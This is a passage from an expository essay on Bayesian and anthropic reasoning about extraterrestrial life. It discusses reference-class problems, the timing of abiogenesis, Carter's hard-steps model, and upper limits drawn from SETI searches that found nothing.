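A problem with self-sampling is that the answer can depend on the reference class. Neal imagines someone who expects there to be 10¹² humans in all and wonders whether Jupiter is home to another 10¹⁶ intelligent beings. If the Jupiter-beings existed, only about one in 10,000 intelligent observers would be human. So if the class includes all intelligent observers, being human divides the odds that the Jupiter-beings exist by about 10,000. If it includes only humans, the odds don't change. Neal objects that a choice of class is not a belief about the world, so it should not affect what we believe about Jupiter. He also asks how intelligent the Jupiter-beings would have to be to count.

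Brewer and colleagues reply that the dependence mostly disappears if we ask about proportions instead of numbers. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If she counts herself as a sample of people from Wales and the United States, the likelihood of her evidence is the Welsh share of that group. If she uses a larger class, such as everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood has a different denominator. But she can split the new share into two factors:

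Welsh share of the total = British share of the total × Welsh share of Britain.

Alice's birth is evidence for a high value of each factor, and she learns the same thing about the Welsh share of Britain as if she had used Britain alone. The class only has to be large enough for the question. If it contained only Alice, the selection step would have no effect, and the calculation would be the same as Neal's.

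The reply works when the extra factor is independent of the one Alice wants to know. If she believed that Britain's share of the total tends to be smaller when the Welsh share of Britain is larger, the wider class would change her answer. The reply also doesn't remove the result that Neal dislikes, because someone who asks about Jupiter-beings needs a class large enough to include them and so has to accept the factor of 10,000. Brewer and colleagues give only an informal argument for their claim and leave a full theory of reference classes to later work.

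Self-sampling also leads to the doomsday argument. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under self-sampling, you are 1,000 times as likely to have that birth rank if there will be 200 billion humans in total as if there will be 200 trillion, so you should shift your odds towards early extinction by that factor. Neal considers this shift absurd. Self-indication cancels it exactly. Brewer and colleagues accept it as a modest effect that good evidence about the future can outweigh. The argument matters for ETI because it extends to other species. If we don't know how long technological species usually last, finding ourselves early in our species' history is evidence under self-sampling that most are short-lived, which lowers the estimate of L.

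### Whitmire's challenge to Carter

The astrophysicist Daniel Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, thinks Carter made a mistake about old evidence, a problem Whitmire takes from the philosopher Clark Glymour. When we already know that something happened, its probability is 1 under every hypothesis, so it seems unable to support any of them. But scientists often use old evidence. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades before Einstein's theory explained it, and they still counted it in the theory's favour.

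Glymour's remedy is to use the probability that the evidence had before anyone knew it. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times and is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Although we know the result, we should still use its likelihood under each hypothesis, which is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. The probability that the coin is fair is then 1/9. Whitmire says we should treat life on Earth the same way and ask how likely it was before it began. It was more likely if life starts easily, so life on Earth is evidence that it does.

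His closest analogy is about his own conception. He assumes that a couple has an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it. If his parents were equally likely to have used contraception or not, his existence makes it 99 percent likely that they did not.

The 2022 paper then used an argument about timescales to set the priors, which gave the hypothesis that life starts easily a prior of nearly 1. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) corrects this by applying the argument to the likelihoods instead. The time life usually takes to begin depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Whitmire argues that two unrelated times are unlikely to be similar, so the usual time for life to begin is probably either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. As a check, he compares the half-lives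 of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes with the length of a year and finds only 38 within a factor of ten.

The chance that life would begin on Earth was about 1 if life usually begins quickly, and below 1/10 if it usually begins slowly. The Bayes factor in favor of life beginning quickly is therefore above 10. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the probability that life usually begins quickly is above about 91 percent.

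Carter's argument doesn't depend on the evidence being old, though Whitmire is right that something we already know happened can still be evidence. The farmer could work out the likelihoods before setting the trap, and they would still be equal, because the trap can only catch mice. The likelihoods depend on which event we assign a probability to. The chance that *Earth* would produce life depends on how easily life starts, but whoever asks the question is certain to be on a planet with life.

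The conception analogy hides this difference. Couples who use contraception and couples who don't live in the same world, and most children come from couples who don't. A person picked at random from everyone alive would therefore be right to guess that their parents didn't use it. Self-sampling and self-indication both give that answer. Hypotheses about the origin of life are different because each applies to every Earth-like planet. If life starts only with great difficulty, that is true on all of them, and nobody comes from a planet where it starts easily. Whitmire's 2025 version of the analogy compares worlds where conception is easy for everyone with worlds where it is hard for everyone. This matches the case of life better, but the answer is less obvious.

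Whitmire's method amounts to choosing Earth in advance, as the star-beings would. In the main example, it would give likelihoods of 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹² and odds of a billion to one, the same as self-indication gives. Whitmire mentions self-indication only as a separate, controversial argument supporting his conclusion. His own Bayes factor sounds modest because he says only that the smaller likelihood is below 1/10. If life's chance on an Earth-like planet could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, his method would give a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, and the presumptuous philosopher's problem would return.

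### A lower limit from one civilization

Baak and Snoek use Whitmire's argument to put a lower limit on the Drake equation. Let n be the expected number of communicating civilizations active in the observable universe, including ours. The chance that there is at least one is

1 − e⁻ⁿ.

This is 5 percent when n is 0.051. They therefore reject lower values at 95 percent confidence, because those values would make our existence too unlikely. Scaling the limit down by the number of stars gives 8×10⁻¹³ for the Milky Way, which is far too low to settle whether we are alone in the galaxy.

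To see what the limit implies, they take their rerun of the model by Sandberg and colleagues and delete every draw with n below 0.051. The share of draws with an expectation below one falls from 48 to 32 percent for the galaxy and from 26 to 2.4 percent for the observable universe.

Deleting draws is a crude way to update, because it rules out an n of 0.05 but leaves the weight of an n of 0.06 unchanged. Bayes' rule would weight each draw by 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That would raise the 97.6 percent to about 99 percent, so the shortcut makes little difference here.

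The formula is also less controversial than the argument Baak and Snoek give for it. It gives the probability that at least one civilization exists somewhere, which is the likelihood under self-sampling and full indexical conditioning. An analyst can accept the formula and still reject Whitmire's claim that the selection effect disappears.

The choice of region is harder to defend. Baak and Snoek use the observable universe because it contains all the stars available to count, but space may continue far beyond it. If the whole universe were 1,000 times as large and similar throughout, there would be 1,000 times as many places for somebody to arise, and the lower limit on n would fall to 0.000051. In an infinite universe there would be no lower limit, and the probability that n exceeds one would return to 74 percent. According to Neal, most current cosmological theories favour an infinite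 universe.

Even if n does exceed one, other civilizations may not exist. In 100 runs of the universe's history with an n of one, about 37 would have no civilization, 37 would have exactly one and 26 would have more. Our existence rules out the empty runs, which leaves 26 out of 63, or 42 percent, with somebody else. Baak and Snoek give the general formula:

P(others exist | at least one exists) = [1 − (1 + n)e⁻ⁿ] / [1 − e⁻ⁿ].

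| Expected civilizations, n | Chance that others exist, given at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.051 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 92.5% |

An n of one has been called a conservative baseline. It is a convenient illustration, but our existence does not favor it over larger values, because 1 − e⁻ⁿ keeps rising as n increases.

The 42 percent figure also depends on the rule, because it comes from counting each inhabited run once. Under self-indication, we count civilizations instead. The 100 runs contain about 100 civilizations, of which 37 are alone in their run and the other 63 percent have company. So even someone certain that n was exactly one would have to choose between 42 and 63 percent.

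### Disagreements about data and about rules

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as the number of habitable planets, the chance that one produces a technological species, and whether we would have detected any nearby ones by now. Better chemistry and telescopes could settle much of this. The size of the whole universe is also a matter of fact, although we can observe only part of it.

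Carter disagrees with Whitmire, and Neal with Brewer and colleagues, about the rule for drawing conclusions from the fact that we exist. Even if they accepted the same prior, the same chance per site and the same number of sites, they could reach different conclusions. No observation of the sky can show whether being born is like being recruited. They can only test each other's rules on invented cases, and each rule gives an answer in some case that its critics find absurd. An analyst with no firm view can vary the rule along with the other inputs.

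The 97.6 percent figure depends on a prior that already gave n a 74 percent chance of exceeding one, a universe not much larger than the part we can see, and a rule that counts an empty universe against a hypothesis.

New data could make the choice of rule much less important. In the main example, suppose astronomers picked one other site at random and found a technological species there. Everyone would multiply their odds that such species are common by a billion, so even someone who had followed Carter and stayed at 50 percent would become practically certain of it.

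## Using the timing of life on Earth

Life on Earth seems to have begun early. Crystals called zircons indicate that Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed microfossils, from Western Australia, are nearly 3.5 billion years old, and disputed traces of life date back more than 4.1 billion years. If abiogenesis were very improbable, we might expect it to have taken much longer.

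In *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common…?* (2002), Lineweaver and Davis compare inferring how common life is from how soon it appeared on Earth to inferring a lottery's odds from how soon somebody won. A gambler who buys one ticket a day and wins within three days probably didn't face odds of a million to one. But because of the selection effect, Earth is like a gambler picked from among the winners.

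Suppose life begins at random on a million planets, at an average rate of once per trillion years on each. After 4.5 billion years, about 4,490 of them have life. The starting dates are spread almost evenly over that period, so life began within the first half-billion years on about 500 of these planets. About one inhabited planet in nine therefore has an early start, even though abiogenesis is extremely rare. If abiogenesis were a thousand times rarer, only four or five planets would have life, but the expected share with an early start would still be about one in nine.

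Observers also need time to evolve, which makes an early start to life even less surprising. If evolution always took at least three billion years to produce observers, then life must have begun in the first 1.5 billion years on every planet that has them today. About a third of those planets would have had life within half a billion years, however rare abiogenesis was.

### How strongly an early start can count

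If life begins at a constant rate λ, the probability density for it to begin at time t is λe^(−λt). We can only observe cases in which it begins within some available window T, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−λT). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood:

λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT)).

When λ is extremely small, the top is close to λ and the bottom is close to λT. The likelihood is then 1/T, and it stays there however much smaller λ becomes. It peaks near λ = 1/t, where it is about 1/(et) as long as T is several times t. The timing can therefore favour the best-fitting rate over an extremely slow one by a factor of at most about

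T / (et).

If life took half a billion years to appear and the window is the 4.5 billion years since Earth formed, the factor is 3.3. If the window is ten billion years, roughly the lifetime of the Sun, the factor is 7.4. Even the larger factor would raise a probability of 10 percent to only 45 percent.

The right T depends on which alternative histories we count. Flambaum, in a comment on the lottery paper, objected that life's rapid appearance tells us hardly anything about other planets. Lineweaver and Davis replied in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis* that life could not have begun recently but did not have to begin rapidly. If it had started a billion years later, its observers would have lived on an older Earth. This is a good reason to extend the window past the present, although the window must still leave time for observers to evolve.

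The date of the earliest life matters as much as the window. The next table measures t from the first oceans. Its fourth row uses the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the organism from which all known life descends. A 2024 genetic study dated LUCA to 4.2 billion years ago. The earliest claimed date for life, from rocks in Quebec, appears in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (2018).

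| Earliest evidence accepted | Billions of years ago | t, in billions of years | Factor if T = 4.4 | Factor if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian microfossils | 3.465 | 0.94 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Greenland stromatolites (layered mats left by microbes) | 3.7 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Carbon in zircons | 4.1 | 0.30 | 5.3 | 12 |
| LUCA | 4.2 | 0.20 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Possible microfossils from Quebec | 4.28 | 0.12 | 13 | 30 |

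In these figures, t is the moment life began, but a fossil only shows that life had begun by then. If t is instead the latest possible date, very fast rates fit as well as any, and the maximum factor rises to T/t. For the original example, this maximum is nine with a window of 4.5 billion years and 20 with a window of ten billion.

### A conclusion that came from the prior

Lineweaver and Davis concluded with 95 percent confidence that life begins on more than 13 percent of planets that resemble the early Earth and are over a billion years old. They allowed for selection by assuming that life could have taken up to twice as long to begin as it did. If q is the chance that life begins within the time it took on Earth, then the probability that it began that early, given that it began within twice that time, is 1/(2 − q). This rises from 1/2 when q is 0 to 1 when q is 1, so the evidence cannot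 favour any value of q over another by more than two to one.

Nearly all of the confidence came from their uniform prior on q. Under that prior, their conclusion had a probability of 93 percent before the fossil evidence, and the early start of life raised it to 95 percent. Under a log-uniform prior with a lower limit of 10⁻¹², the same conclusion has a probability of 10 percent before the evidence and 12 percent after it.

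In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) traced the result to this prior. In terms of the average wait for life, μ = 1/λ, a uniform prior on q is proportional to 1/μ², so it makes very long waits improbable before any evidence is considered. Brewer instead used a log-uniform prior on μ. His posterior peaked near the time life took to appear on Earth, then levelled off above zero for longer waits. Without an upper limit on μ, the total probability is infinite, so no confidence level can be calculated. He concluded that Earth could still have the only life in the universe, in which case its early start was moderately lucky.

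Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, added a minimum time for observers to evolve. They used the ratio T/t, where T is the time within which life had to begin for observers to exist by now, and t is the upper limit on how long life took to begin. In their optimistic case, T was 3 billion years and t was 0.2 billion, so the ratio was 15. In a conservative case, observers needed at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, which reduced T to 0.9 billion years. With t at 0.8 billion, the ratio was only 1.1.

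They also compared three priors. Spreading probability evenly over λ made fast abiogenesis almost certain with or without the evidence, and spreading it evenly over 1/λ did the same for slow abiogenesis. The evidence made much difference only with the log-uniform prior, and the result then depended on the prior's lower limit. The table below applies their optimistic factor of 15 to log-uniform priors with an upper limit of 1,000 origins per billion years. It gives the chance that λ is below 0.001 per billion years, which would mean life begins on fewer than one planet in 300 within three billion years.

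| Lower limit for λ, per billion years | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹¹ | 57% | 16% |
| 10⁻²² | 76% | 32% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 94% | 70% |

### Kipping's odds

*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) avoids choosing a prior on λ by comparing only the two extremes, very fast and very slow abiogenesis. It also treats the rate at which intelligence evolves as unknown. Life and intelligence both had to arise within a 5.3-billion-year window, from the first oceans to about 0.9 billion years from now, when the brightening Sun is expected to have left too little carbon dioxide in the air for plants.

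If both processes are slow, all the pairs of waiting times that fit into the window are about equally likely. A short wait for life leaves room for more possible waits for intelligence, so slow abiogenesis produces an early start about twice as often as it would without the second process. This halves the odds in favour of fast abiogenesis from T/t to

T / (2t).

Kipping presents these odds as a minimum because they are higher if intelligence evolves faster. The minimum was 2.8 to 1 with the Australian microfossils and 8.7 to 1 with the carbon in zircons. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), he used the new date for LUCA and got 13 to 1, which passes the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence.

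Kipping showed that the odds stay above 10 to 1 for any lifespan of the biosphere, but only if LUCA lived exactly 4.2 billion years ago. His 68 percent error range for the odds runs from 9.9 to 18.4. He also warns that the date is a recent estimate and may not hold up. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) describes a LUCA that seems to have been advanced, with an early immune system and an ecosystem of other microbes around it. If the date is right, life must have begun well before LUCA, which would raise the odds further. But the date would also put a complex cell only 200 million years after the first oceans, which is a reason to question it.

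People with very different priors can agree on the 13 to 1 ratio, as Kipping says, but they still need a prior to turn it into a probability. Someone who gave the two extremes equal odds would become 93 percent sure that abiogenesis is fast, while someone who gave fast abiogenesis a 1 percent chance would reach only 12 percent.

### How the rival likelihoods fit together

Brewer and colleagues use a window that ends at the present, while Kipping's runs to the end of Earth's habitable life. They use a simplified version of Kipping's likelihood to show that the two likelihoods are compatible. In their full likelihood, which is the product of three factors, A is the present age of the Earth and N is the number of habitable planets.

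| Factor | Probability that life begins |
|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−NλT) | on at least one of the N planets |
| (1 − e^(−λA)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) | by age A, if it begins within T |
| λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λA)) | at time t, if it begins by age A |

Brewer's likelihood is the bottom row, and multiplying it by the middle row gives Kipping's. With t = 0.5, A = 4.5 and T = 10 billion years, the bottom row favours the best-fitting rate over an extremely slow one by a factor of 3.3. The middle row multiplies this by 10/4.5, or 2.2, because very slow abiogenesis would usually start life later than Earth's present age. The product is 7.4, the figure for the longer window. The choice between 3.3 and 7.4 depends on whether we treat the date at which we exist as background knowledge or as evidence.

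The top row again uses the at-least-one-observer rule. With Frank and Sullivan's 4×10²¹ habitable-zone planets, this rule starts to count against slow abiogenesis only when λ falls to around 10⁻²³ per billion years. The derivation also assumes that every inhabited planet has the same number of observers, whether life began there early or late. Brewer and colleagues admit this may be unrealistic.

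### Carter's hard steps

Intelligence appeared late in Earth's history, although life may have started early. In 1983, Carter pointed out that humans took about five billion years to appear, which is half the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime. It is odd that the two times are so close, because evolution has little to do with the nuclear fusion that determines how long the Sun lasts.

If intelligence typically evolved much faster than it did on Earth, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two timescales would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter favored the view that it typically takes far longer. Most planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so unusually quickly, within their star's lifetime. On this view, our late arrival suggests that intelligence is rare.

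He supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* defines as steps that are against the odds in the time allowed. If n such steps must happen in order, at low rates λ₁ to λₙ, the chance of completing them all by time t is about

λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!.

Among planets that complete all n steps by time T, the fraction that has finished by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. The rates cancel, so this fraction doesn't depend on how hard each step was. On average, the steps divide the window into n + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left after the final step. On the planets that succeed, a step that would normally take 100 billion years takes the same average time as one that would normally take 100 trillion.

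About a sixth of the habitable window remains (0.9 of 5.3 billion years), which suggests five hard steps. Under a newer estimate, the biosphere will last another 1.8 billion years, which suggests only two or three. Carter initially estimated one or two, when he expected Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun lasts. A single interval cannot settle the number, because even with just one hard step, there would be a 17 percent chance of having 0.9 billion years or less left out of 5.3.

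Hard steps also weaken the argument from life's early start. If abiogenesis were the first of five hard steps, it would take about 0.9 billion years on average, and a start within 0.2 billion would not be very surprising. Kipping's model treats the whole evolution of intelligence as a single chance event. If we replace that event with four hard steps, his odds of 13 to 1 in favour of fast abiogenesis fall to about 5.6 to 1, and with nine, to about 3 to 1. Flambaum suggested around ten steps between simple life and humans. The odds of 13 to 1 are therefore a minimum only if intelligence needed no more than one hard step.

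Kipping's model rules out intelligence that typically evolves in far less than a billion years, but it gives only 3 to 2 odds that intelligence is rare. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion by including the dates of several transitions, such as the origins of complex cells and of sexual reproduction. They found that the expected times for these transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The dates can be evidence that a step was slow, but they can't be used to tell an expected wait of 100 billion years from one of 10²⁰ years, so how far the estimate exceeds Earth's lifetime depends mostly on the prior.

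### Were the steps really hard?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

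Mills and colleagues accept that this even spacing appears to support the hard-steps model. It supports the model less than it appears to, because the model predicts equal gaps only on average. If we draw four gaps at random as the model implies, the longest is less than three times as long as the shortest in only about 10 percent of draws.

People usually call these steps improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that other lineages may have taken the same step, earlier or in parallel, and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species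 of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

The other explanation is that the first lineage kept out any others. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that began later, and the oxygen it eventually released would have destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. In that case, we can infer little from a single origin about how probable the origin of life was.

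Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow build-up of oxygen. Complex cells and animals probably could not have evolved before about 2.2 billion years ago, because the air held almost no oxygen. Humans can live permanently only in air with more than half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. An open fire needs nearly 90 percent of today's level. Humans may therefore have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

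This is a good answer to Carter's claim that nothing obvious would have delayed us, but it leaves part of his puzzle unsolved. If oxygen usually takes about four billion years to build up, we still need to explain why that is close to how long a planet stays habitable. If it usually takes much longer, oxygenation is itself a hard step. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim to have refuted Carter's model.

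### From Earth to other planets

All of these calculations estimate how quickly life would begin if Earth's history were run again. Spiegel and Turner point out that λ probably varies between planets, and that observers are more likely to find themselves where it is high. Suppose life begins within 100 million years on one rocky planet in 1,000 and never begins on the others. Every observer would see an early start, and anyone who took their own planet as typical would overestimate f_l by a factor of 1,000. Kipping gives a similar warning about his 13 to 1 figure, because planets with conditions like the early Earth's could be very rare.

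Spiegel and Turner also consider the effect of finding a second origin of life. If life had arisen independently on Mars within half a billion years, and λ were the same on both planets, the chance that λ is below 0.001 (given in the earlier table) would fall to about six in a million, even with a lower limit on λ of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Telescopes could also test the later steps by studying the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars. Mills and colleagues expect few of these planets to show any sign of life if abiogenesis is hard. If life starts easily but oxygen rarely builds up, many of the planets should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth, with signs of microbes but almost no oxygen. If none of the steps is hard, oxygen should be common on the older planets.

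## Updating on searches that found nothing

Astronomers have searched for signs of technology beyond Earth since 1960. *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species* (Grimaldi, 2026) counts more than 200 searches and no confirmed detection. A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence unless it had no chance of succeeding, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to succeed.

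The philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihoods to analyze failed searches in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). Suppose a search has a chance s of finding certain agents if they exist, and never reports agents that don't exist. The probability of finding nothing is 1 − s if the agents exist and 1 if they don't, so finding nothing multiplies the odds that they exist by 1 − s. If the odds start even, finding nothing lowers the probability that they exist to about 9 percent when s is 90 percent, but only to about 49.7 percent when s is 1 percent. Sober applied the same reasoning to gaps in the fossil record. Failing to find an intermediate form is evidence that none existed, but usually weak evidence, because few animals leave fossils.

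### The rule of three

A radio survey usually looks at many stars, and it limits f, the fraction of stars with a transmitter that the survey could detect. If the stars are independent, the chance that n of them all turn out blank is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nf).

The chance of n blank results falls to 5 percent when nf is about 3, because e⁻³ is 0.0498. By what statisticians call the rule of three, f is therefore below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence after n blank results. If a search of a thousand stars finds nothing, the upper limit on f is about 0.3 percent.

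The 95 percent means that if f were above the limit, the survey would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. Reading it as a 95 percent probability that f is below the limit is the inverse fallacy again. Turning the limit into a probability requires a prior.

The rule also assumes that the survey would notice every detectable transmitter. In practice, the software catches only a fraction η of detectable signals, and a transmitter may point at Earth for only a fraction D of the time, which is called its duty cycle. Each star then gives a detection with probability fηD, and the limit becomes

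f < 3 / (nηD).

A beacon that swept past Earth 1 percent of the time would weaken the limit a hundredfold.

Few teams have measured η carefully. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, created 10,000 artificial signals and found that his team's software recovered 94 percent of them. He then simulated a widely used method that averages the data over time. It recovered 25 percent of signals whose frequency drifted by two hertz per second and 6 percent of those that drifted by nine hertz per second. Real signals should drift, because a transmitter on a spinning, orbiting planet accelerates relative to Earth. A survey that detects 6 percent of signals needs about 16 times as many stars to reach the same limit as one that detects 94 percent.

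### Three current limits

Since 2016, the UCLA team has pointed the Green Bank Telescope at 151 targets, with 70,857 known stars in the beam. It looked for narrowband signals, which occupy a tiny range of frequencies, because human transmitters constantly produce signals narrower than about a millionth of their frequency and no known natural source does. The software detected about 106 million narrowband signals, and the team traced all of them to human technology.

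Margot concludes that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter that the search could detect. By the formula above, that limit corresponds to about 50,000 stars, because the rest of the 70,857 are farther away. It covers only transmitters that point at Earth all the time and are about 2,300 times as strong as the radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which was the most powerful radio transmitter on Earth. Gas between the stars also makes distant signals flicker. Away from the plane of the galaxy, a search has about a 30 percent chance of catching a signal that only just reaches the detection threshold, so the limit for such signals should be about three times as high.

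The number of stars a survey covers can also increase without new observations. Breakthrough Listen, the largest search programme so far, observed 1,327 nearby stars, but it also recorded whatever lay behind them. An earlier count from a star catalogue found 288,315 stars in the telescope beams. Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, used a model of the galaxy to include stars too faint or too crowded for the catalogue, and estimated the total at 6,182,364. About 301,000 of these lie within 8,200 light-years, which gives an upper limit of one star in 100,000 for strong, continuous transmitters with an almost constant frequency. If Margot's simulation is a fair guide to the software used in these surveys, the limit for a signal that drifts by two hertz per second would be about four times weaker.

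Narrowband searches would miss a civilization that spread its transmissions over a wide range of frequencies, as modern human technology increasingly does. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for such transmissions in a Very Large Array radio survey of the sky. Croft initially matched 51 radio sources to stars. Fifty of the stars were of kinds known to emit radio waves naturally, and the remaining source turned out not to be at its star's position.

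Flares are a serious confounder, so Croft counted a detection as a possible transmitter only if a flare was unlikely to explain it. At most stars, including nearly all the small red ones, only very bright emission qualified. When he measured every star individually, one steady detection remained, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. Croft did not subtract the expected false alarms, so his limits match 4.7/n, the 95 percent figure for one detection, instead of 3/n.

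| Search | Stars behind the limit | Signal | Weakest transmitter covered | Fraction of stars, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margot | About 50,000 within 20,000 light-years | Narrowband, 1.15–1.73 GHz | 5×10¹⁶ watts | 1 in 16,000 |
| Mason and colleagues | 301,000 within 8,200 light-years | Narrowband and nearly constant, 1.1–3.45 GHz | 5×10¹⁶ watts | 1 in 100,000 |
| Croft | 206,000 within 326 light-years | Broadband and steady, 2–4 GHz | 1.1×10¹⁰ watts per hertz | 1 in 43,000 |

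These limits leave room for many powerful transmitters. If the rest of the galaxy resembles the stars surveyed, one per 100,000 stars would still mean a million among 100 billion stars. Civilizations like ours could be even more common, because Earth leaks only about 400 watts per hertz in total at similar frequencies, nearly 30 million times less than the weakest transmitter covered by Croft's limit.

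### How much has been searched?

A signal could come from any direction and distance, at any frequency, strength and bandwidth, and might repeat once a second or once a century. In 2018, Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar combined eight such dimensions into a single volume and calculated that the main radio searches had covered about 6×10⁻¹⁸ of it, like a large hot tub's worth of water from Earth's oceans. Searches have expanded since then, but Grimaldi still calls the explored share "minute".

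The share of the search volume covered depends on where one sets the boundaries of each dimension, and it differs from s, the chance that a search would have succeeded. For example, a hot tub of seawater certainly contains bacteria but probably no whales. To find s, the analyst has to combine the volume searched with an assumption about how many signals there are and which parts of the volume they occupy. Even a small search would easily find powerful transmitters that never switch off, so finding nothing is strong evidence against large numbers of them, but hardly any evidence against weak or occasional signals.

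### From a limit to a probability

Suppose a survey of 1,000 stars finds nothing, and two analysts use the result to estimate the probability that f is below one in a million. The analyst with a uniform prior gets 0.1 percent. The analyst with a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹² to 1 gets about 69 percent, up from 50 percent before the survey. Both would report almost the same upper limit on f.

The two analysts still disagree because a search of 1,000 stars that finds nothing rules out high values of f but cannot distinguish between low ones. The likelihood of the result is 0.999 if f is one in a million and almost 1 if it is one in a trillion. Values below about one in 10,000 therefore keep nearly all the weight that the prior gave them, and only the log-uniform prior gave them much. The table shows how slowly the analysts' estimates converge with more data.

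| Blank stars | Chance that f is below one in a million, uniform prior | Same, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 98% |

Even searching a million stars and finding nothing would barely change the probability that the galaxy has any transmitters. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of transmitters is below one only if f is below 10⁻¹¹. The log-uniform prior gives this a probability of 8 percent, which rises to only 17 percent after the million blank results.

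Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, studied the same problem in terms of distance. They asked how many signals from the whole galaxy are crossing Earth on average, whether or not anyone notices them. If that average is k and a search can reach a share w of the galaxy's transmitters, the likelihood of finding nothing is

e^(−wk).

Finding nothing is therefore evidence against values of k well above 1/w, but hardly any evidence against smaller values. A complete search for transmitters like the Arecibo radar within 500 light-years would cover about a million stars, but w would be only a few in 100,000. Finding nothing would lower the probability that k is at least one from about 46 to 33 percent. If a search out to 1,000 light-years found nothing, the probability that over 100 such signals are crossing Earth would still be more than 10 percent. Even one such signal would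 become unlikely only if astronomers found nothing out to about 40,000 light-years, a search that would require receivers thousands of times more sensitive than those of 2018.

These percentages also depend on the lower limit of a log-uniform prior. Grimaldi and Marcy chose a limit to express maximum uncertainty about whether any signal is reaching Earth, so the probability starts near 50 percent. With a lower limit of 10⁻²⁰ for k, the search out to 500 light-years would lower the probability from 27 to 17 percent.

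Finding a signal would be far more informative than failing to find one. Grimaldi and Marcy calculate that if astronomers found one Arecibo-like signal from within 1,000 light-years, more than 100 others would almost certainly be crossing Earth. The only transmitter in the galaxy would be very unlikely to lie in the tiny part searched. This conclusion hardly depends on the prior.

### Have we missed them?

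Optimists often attribute the lack of detections to incomplete searches. Signals may have reached Earth since 1960 but been too faint or at frequencies no one was monitoring, in which case better telescopes would soon find others. Grimaldi tests this by asking how many signals people must have missed in those 65 years for there to be a 95 percent chance that one is detectable today.

If signals last much longer than 65 years and a search can reach a small share w of the galaxy's transmitters, there must have been about 3/w missed signals for a 95 percent chance that at least one source is within range. This is the rule of three in reverse. Each missed signal could have come from anywhere in the galaxy, so its source has a chance w of being within range, and the 95 percent chance requires an average of about three sources in range. For a search that reached the whole galaxy, five missed signals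 would be enough. For one limited to about 1,000 light-years, the number rises to roughly 10,000, or one every two days since 1960. The number falls below one a year only if the search reaches at least 12,000 light-years, and even then the expected number of detectable signals is only three or four among billions of stars.

The odds improve if nearly all transmitters are within 1,000 light-years of Earth or if most appeared in the past 1,000 years, but Grimaldi finds neither idea plausible. His result leaves open whether anyone exists, but it counts against the hope that many signals have already passed unnoticed and that the next nearby search will therefore succeed.

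Spahn and Teufl instead estimate the chance that any signal has arrived. In their main calculations, they assume that signals carry 500 light-years, which they call generous. In one example, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet, life follows roughly Earth's timetable and civilizations transmit for 1,000 years on average. The chance of contact is then 23 percent. It falls to 5.5 percent if signals carry 300 light-years. They think signals like Earth's leakage would carry less than ten light-years, which lowers the chance to less than 0.1 percent.

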